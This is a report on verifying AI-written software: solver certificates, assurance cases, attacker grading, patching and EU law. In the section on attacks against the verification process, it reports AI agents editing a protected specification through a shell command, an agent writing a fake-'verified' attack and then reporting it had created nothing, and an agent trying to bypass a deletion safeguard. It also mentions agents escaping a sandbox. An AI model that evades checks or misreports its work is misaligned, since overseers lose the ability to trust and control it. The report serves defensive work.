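Lean has two ways to evaluate a function. The kernel can follow the function's logical definition step by step, or a proof can run the compiled version, which is much faster, and accept its result as fact. For one function that cuts pieces out of text, the two methods gave different results on an extreme input. Lean could therefore prove that an empty piece of text was equal to a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

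The kernel can't check the compiler's answer, so Lean adds it to the proof as an extra *axiom*, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. In this case the kernel worked correctly, but the axiom was false. Listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have revealed the extra one, so Serbanuta and colleagues' rule of allowing only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected this proof. That rule would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, which exploited the kernel directly and needed no extra axiom.

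Banning compiled evaluation has a drawback, because some serious projects use it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives the example of a project to verify code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, where part of the checking relies on Lean's compiler.

### Making a solver show its work

The solvers behind Dafny, Verus and SPARK can be wrong too. When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it, but when it reports that none exists, the user normally has to trust it. Philipp's solution is to make the solver produce a *certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a small program can check. Suppose a solver reports that no true or false values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four of these conditions:

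1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The certificate needs only two steps. The first adds the conclusion that *x* is true and cites conditions 1 and 2. To check this, the program sets *x* to false. Condition 1 then makes *y* true, which violates condition 2, so *x* must be true. The second step cites that conclusion and conditions 3 and 4. If *x* is true, condition 3 makes *y* true, which violates condition 4, so *x* has no possible value. Because the certificate lists the conditions to use, the checker never has to search, which keeps the checker simple enough to verify.

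Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, build checkers for several kinds of solver. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote one checker in Isabelle with a proof that it accepts only valid certificates, then a faster one in Rust that they verified with Verus. A person reviews the Isabelle specifications and their Rust counterparts, which come to about 5,100 lines. Nobody reviewed the rest of the agents' work, which included 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust.

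This is circular, because Verus relies on the solver z3, one of the programs Philipp doesn't want to trust. Philipp therefore extended z3 to write certificates and rechecked all 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to z3 about the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs. Two separately written checkers accepted the answers to 3,710 of the queries, and a single checker accepted the answers to the other 16. The whole process took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus itself. It also confirmed that each query matched the form it had one step earlier in Verus.

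Nine of the 17 examples came from Philipp's own tutorial, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features, so the result doesn't show that the method works on every Verus program. A second test used a different type of solver, which researchers have used to search for attacks on protocols. The Isabelle and Rust checkers both accepted 15,662 of 15,693 proofs. Another 322 runs used solver settings that didn't support certificates.

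Philipp's tests show why the checkers themselves need proofs of correctness. Three existing, unverified certificate checkers accepted false proofs that certain conditions were impossible to satisfy. Five solvers, including z3, wrongly reported that problems had no solution. One of them, Sundance, ignored commands that withdrew earlier conditions, so it produced a valid certificate for a different problem from the one it was given. A checker therefore has to read the original problem as well as the certificate.

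Certificates don't protect against mistakes made before Verus calls the solver, z3. The version of Verus that Philipp used has three known bugs that can let a program with a false claim pass verification. In each case, Verus sends z3 the wrong problem, and z3 solves that problem correctly. Philipp argues that the certificate checkers are safe from these bugs because they don't use the affected features, and because a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also accepts every certificate. An agent's unpacking function would not have that second check.

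### Attacking the process around the proof

Philipp also tested whether a dishonest agent could get a false result approved. The first plan was to have AI agents try to deceive the system, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Philipp then used a fixed list of attacks:

| Attack | Attempts | Accepted before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Mismatch in the translation for the solver | 39 | 0 |
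| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that reports the result | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers stopped every false certificate, and all 14 successful attacks got past the ordinary software around the checkers. For example, the system blocked agents from changing a specification in an editor, but they could still change it with a shell command.

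The changes to the reporting code were the most serious. A checker can correctly reject a certificate and still print "verified", because the proof doesn't cover the code that prints text. One of the AI agents had written such an attack before it stopped, but reported that it had created nothing. Philipp responded by locking the files that contain this code, so that any later change raises an alarm.

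After the repairs, the system stopped every attack on the list. But Philipp designed the repairs with these attacks in mind, so the test can't show how the system would handle new ones. Earlier reviews suggest that new ones exist. Four of six independent reviews of the rules for checking Verus's translation found errors, even though the agents' own software had reported full success every time. In the fourth, a reviewer found that two programs read the same specially written name differently, which let a false proof through. All the reviewers and programmers were Claude models, so they may miss the same errors.

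Some attacks would pass verification even if every safeguard worked. For example, the specification for one checker requires only that the certificates it accepts are valid. A version that also secretly copied its input elsewhere would meet that specification, so a person has to notice that the specification doesn't forbid copying.

The safeguards also run under the same computer account as the agents they constrain, so an agent could probably disable them if it tried. Even a cooperative agent once tried to bypass a safeguard that had stopped it from deleting an old file branch, and a separate permission system had to block the attempt. Philipp leaves stronger isolation to future work. A company could start by running the final checks on a separate machine with its own copies of the specification and the checkers, where the agents can submit proofs but can't change anything else.

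## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

By now the company might have a proof about the unpacking function, fuzzing results for the code that reads archives, and a red team's report on the whole service. None of these alone shows that customers' files are safe. To decide whether to deploy, the company can combine them in an *assurance case*, a written argument that evidence justifies confidence in a system.

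### An assurance case for the archive service

An assurance case divides a top claim into subclaims. For each subclaim, it gives the evidence and the *defeaters*, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if true. The company can take its top claim from the threat model: someone with only customer accounts can't read, change or delete a file outside their own folder.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubts |
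|---|---|---|
| A. The unpacking function changes nothing outside the customer's folder | Proof of containment | The specification may allow harmful links, or an assumption may be false |
| B. A malformed archive can't take over the unpacking program | Memory-safe language, fuzzing of the unproved parser | The fuzzer may have missed rare inputs |
| C. Even an attacker who controls the unpacking program can reach only one customer's folder | Operating system restrictions, a red team that starts with control of the program | The operating system may have a flaw or a wrong setting |
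| D. The rest of the service picks the right folder and protects downloads too | Security tests, AI review, red-teaming of the assembled system | Nobody may have tried the right attack, such as two uploads at once |
| E. The running service is the version that the company checked | Build records, final checks on a separate machine | The build may have skipped a proof |

The case should also list the threats it does not cover, which here include stolen passwords, employees who can log in to the server, and archives that fill the disk.

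Subclaim C protects the files even if A or B is false, so the top claim holds if

> D and E are true, and either C is true or A and B are both true.

Suppose the company is 95% confident in A, 80% in B, 90% in C, 90% in D and 99% in E. If the doubts are independent, its confidence in the top claim should be

> [1 − (1 − 0.95 × 0.80) × (1 − 0.90)] × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 87%.

Complete certainty about A would add less than half a percentage point, while raising D from 90% to 95% would add almost five. The company should therefore work on the rest of the service next rather than on a better proof.

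These percentages are guesses, and one mistake can make several subclaims false. For example, a team that forgot about links when it wrote the specification probably forgot them in its tests too. Without assuming that C, D and E are independent, the company can only add their chances of being false, which gives 21%. Its confidence in the top claim should then be at least 79%.

Someone who didn't write the assurance case should look for defeaters, which are reasons its argument could fail. zkSecurity, which offers this as a service, recommends attacking the verification work itself by asking whether the theorem describes the real system and whether the company deployed the code it verified.

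### How Common Criteria grades attackers

The top claim limits what attackers can reach, but not how skilled or patient they are. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smartcards, includes both in the claim. Its five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, require resistance to increasingly strong attackers, although the first two levels assume the same attacker strength.

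Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), a manual for evaluators, scores an attack by adding points for five factors. The last two columns of the table apply this method to an invented attack on an open-source archive program.

| Factor | Possible points | Attack without AI | Same attack with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | Three months: 10 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | Expert: 6 | Beginner: 0 |
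| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | 0 to 10 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | 0 to 9 | Specialized: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **1** |

At 20 points, the attack requires an attacker of "High" strength, so the program can still pass the first four levels. If an AI model lets a beginner do the same thing in a week, the total falls to 1. A product fails every level if a working attack on it is worth less than 10 points, so this program would now fail all five without any change to its code.

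The manual already allows for such a change, noting that expertise or equipment can replace time and that freely available tools can make up for a lack of expertise. AI is less able to supply inside knowledge and access, which together can add as many as 21 points. But they add nothing if the code is public and anyone can open an account. Almost any attack on such a service therefore falls into the lowest grade if AI makes it quick and easy.

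An attack that needs a restricted AI model might score more points, because the manual counts tools with restricted distribution as "bespoke" equipment, worth seven points. It may soon lose those points, since ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported in July that models anyone can download might match the most advanced ones within 9 to 12 months.

The people who maintain these grades have begun to discuss AI. O'Donoghue's *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026) lists agentic AI as a "new topic" in judging how long a software attack takes. *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a panel at this autumn's Common Criteria conference (ICCC), covered how AI is changing the calculation of attackers' strength. Neither gives new point values.

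Two standards in preparation cover products that contain AI rather than code written by AI. ISO/IEC 26160 is for evaluating AI functions inside products, and ISO/IEC 25959, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), applies the attacker grades to products based on deep learning. The manual says its point values may need adjusting for particular technologies, so certification authorities can adjust them without waiting for a new standard. A new edition of the evaluation method, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May, so buyers should ask which edition and which point values an evaluator used.

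Old certificates may also leave out the flaws that now matter. Guidance from FMV, the Swedish agency that certifies products under Common Criteria, requires evaluators to report leftover flaws only if an attacker one grade above the one they assumed could exploit them. If AI raises attackers by two grades, a buyer won't have a full list of the flaws those attackers can exploit.

Attackers can also combine flaws that look minor on their own. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected part of Android phones with Qualcomm chips. It used four vulnerabilities, each worth only six to eight points for discovery on the smartcard scale. That scale doesn't really account for attacks with several parts. ENISA warns that AI models have become good at building such chains, so companies can no longer treat low-risk flaws as harmless. The company should therefore grade the whole chain that leads to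 a customer's file, as well as each flaw in it.

### Whether defenders must remove every flaw

If the company waited until it had found every flaw, it would never deploy. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that defenders are winning as long as finding and exploiting a flaw undetected costs more than the system's assets are worth, and rejects the common saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. Defenders can make exploits harder to build, limit what attackers gain from each one, or watch for intruders. With good monitoring, attackers have to be perfect, because one mistake can give them away.

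The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) argues that attackers do have a structural advantage, because they need only one path to succeed. In its model, an attacker must complete every step on at least one path to cause a breach. But the same model supports Gaynor. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each gives an attacker an independent 10% chance of getting in. The chance that at least one flaw lets the attacker in is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the company puts the whole program behind a barrier that the attacker has a 10% chance of crossing, the chance of a breach falls to about 9%, even though all 20 flaws remain.

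Under Gaynor's rule, security depends on prices, and AI lowers the price of attacks. If customers' files are worth $5,000 to a thief, an attack that takes $20,000 of expert labor loses money, but one that takes $500 of computing is profitable. zkSecurity expects smaller targets to become attractive for this reason. It cites counts of cryptocurrency hacks that rose from 16 in January 2026 to about 40 a month from April to June and 50 in August. August's losses were about half of July's. Attackers seem to be striking more often for less money, though the counts don't show how many used AI.

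Detection helps only if someone acts on it quickly. ENISA cites research in which 75% of breached organizations had logs that should have revealed the intrusion, but the warnings were scattered across tools and nobody acted on them. It also cites a median of 72 minutes between an attacker's first access and the theft of data, so an alarm read the next morning will often be too late.

The decision to deploy therefore depends on the possible damage as well as the chance of a breach. Confidence of 87% may be enough for a service that stores holiday photographs and can shut down within minutes, but not for one that stores medical records. Gaynor also warns that developers tend to overestimate how hard their defenses are to bypass, and recommends using a red team to measure the difficulty.

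### Memory safety and containment

A *memory-safe language* prevents a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't, usually by checking each access or rejecting unsafe code before it runs. This removes a whole class of flaws, called memory-safety bugs. astrangeattractor writes in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* that these bugs make up 70% of all security vulnerabilities.

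That share can't apply to every kind of software, because languages such as Python already prevent most of these bugs. Memory safety accounted for only 16% of the scenarios in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, which covers several languages. Rewriting a parser from C in a memory-safe language could remove many of its serious flaws, but it wouldn't prevent path traversal. The language's own runtime can also have memory errors, as Lean's did.

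Running the unpacking program in a sandbox limits the damage from the flaws that remain. The archive service could separate its privileges like this:

1. The upload page saves the archive but doesn't open it.
2. A small launcher looks up which customer is logged in and starts the unpacking program with access to that archive and that customer's folder only.
3. The launcher also sets limits on time, memory and disk space.
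4. If the unpacking program tries to open any other file, the operating system refuses and raises an alarm.

An attacker who takes over the unpacking program can then damage only their own files, unless they also defeat the operating system or the launcher. Downloads need the same restriction to stop the link attack.

The barrier also reduces how much code needs a proof. An archive parser may have tens of thousands of lines, but the launcher, which is the small critical part that Anderson recommended, might need only about a hundred. The company could prove that the launcher always chooses the logged-in customer's folder, and rely on fuzzing for the parser.

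Such a barrier held in DARPA's quadcopter exercise, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a tested sandbox, so we need separate evidence that a barrier will hold. For subclaim C, the red team should start inside the unpacking program, as if an attacker had already exploited a flaw in the parser.

### When evidence expires

zkSecurity considers a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed, because attackers have improved. Other evidence also suggests that clean results lose value quickly. In tests by the security company Forescout, 93% of AI models failed at building exploits, while a year later half of the tested models succeeded. AI also helped Forescout find four unknown vulnerabilities in the network software OpenNDS, including one that its own experts had missed in an earlier analysis.

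The code review study by Yang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much a clean review loses when a better model appears. GPT-6 sol found 58 of the 117 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed. If a service still has five flaws like those, and the newer model finds each independently with that probability, the chance that it finds at least one is

> 1 − (59/117)^5 ≈ 97%.

An attacker's search would usually be harder, because the reviewers in that study saw the exact change that had introduced each flaw. But the company still shouldn't rely on the older review once attackers can use the newer model.

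Proofs age differently. A stronger attacker can't find an exception to a true theorem, but may find a fault in what the proof takes for granted. The company should therefore repeat different checks for different reasons:

| Evidence | After a code change | When a stronger model comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Check it again, along with the code that calls the function | Attack the specification and assumptions, and update the checkers |
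| Fuzzing | Replay saved inputs, then fuzz the changed code | Have the model write new harnesses and inputs |
| AI review | Review the change and the code it affects | Review the whole service |
| Red-teaming | Replay old exploits, and attack again after major changes | Run a new campaign |

The assurance case helps the company decide which checks to repeat after a change. If an agent rewrites the download page, for example, the proof for subclaim A still holds, but the tests and red-teaming for subclaim D are out of date. zkSecurity also suggests updating the company's AI search tools after each discovery so they can find the same type of flaw in later versions and elsewhere in the code.

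Certification schemes have some rules for rechecking products. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if at least 30 days have passed between the last search and the final report. The EU's scheme has ENISA guidelines on minor and major changes to certified products. A company that deploys new code every day must recheck much more often and automate most of the work.

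### Patching before attackers strike

How quickly the company must repair a flaw depends on how soon attackers can use it. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate that the mean time to exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities has fallen to minus seven days, which means that attackers had a working exploit an average of one week before the patch.

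CERT-EU concludes from a mean of minus seven days that exploitation typically begins before a patch exists, but a mean can't show what is typical. If attackers exploit four flaws five days after their patches and a fifth flaw 55 days before its patch, the mean is also minus seven days, yet a company that always patched within four days would avoid four of the five attacks. The mean also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited.

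Suppose a patch comes out on day 0, the company installs it on day *P*, and attackers begin exploiting the flaw on day *E*. If *E* is earlier than *P*, the company is exposed for *P* − *E* days. If attackers begin seven days before the patch comes out (*E* = −7), installing it on day 1 instead of day 14 reduces the exposure from 21 days to eight. Faster patching can't remove the seven days before the patch existed, so the company has to rely on containment and detection during that time.

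A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* warns that AI can do this in minutes. The company can repair its own server code before outsiders see the change, so the risk is mainly in the packages and operating system it gets from others.

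ENISA argues that approval is now often the slowest step, because the committees that authorize changes can't meet in the few minutes available. It expects some critical services to need automatic patching, but warns that this could break systems. The company could decide in advance which updates to install as soon as they pass its tests. If a serious flaw has no patch yet, the company could turn off uploads until one is ready.

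### Duties under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this work a legal duty for manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU. According to Ethiack's *ECB Cyber Resilience AI Deadline*, Article 14 of the Act has required them since September 11, 2026 to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack.

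The Act applies in full from December 11, 2027. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the Act's requirements as security by design and managing vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. The plan also calls for timely patching and for methods that eliminate whole classes of flaws, such as memory-safe development. A company that only runs an online service may instead fall under other rules, such as the NIS2 Directive on critical sectors.

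The Commission describes the Cyber Resilience Act's duties in terms of products, so on that description a manufacturer has the same duties whether its employees or its coding agents wrote the code. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including misuse for cyberattacks. ENISA does address code written by AI. It recommends that developers train their models to suggest code that is secure by design, but this recommendation is not legally binding.
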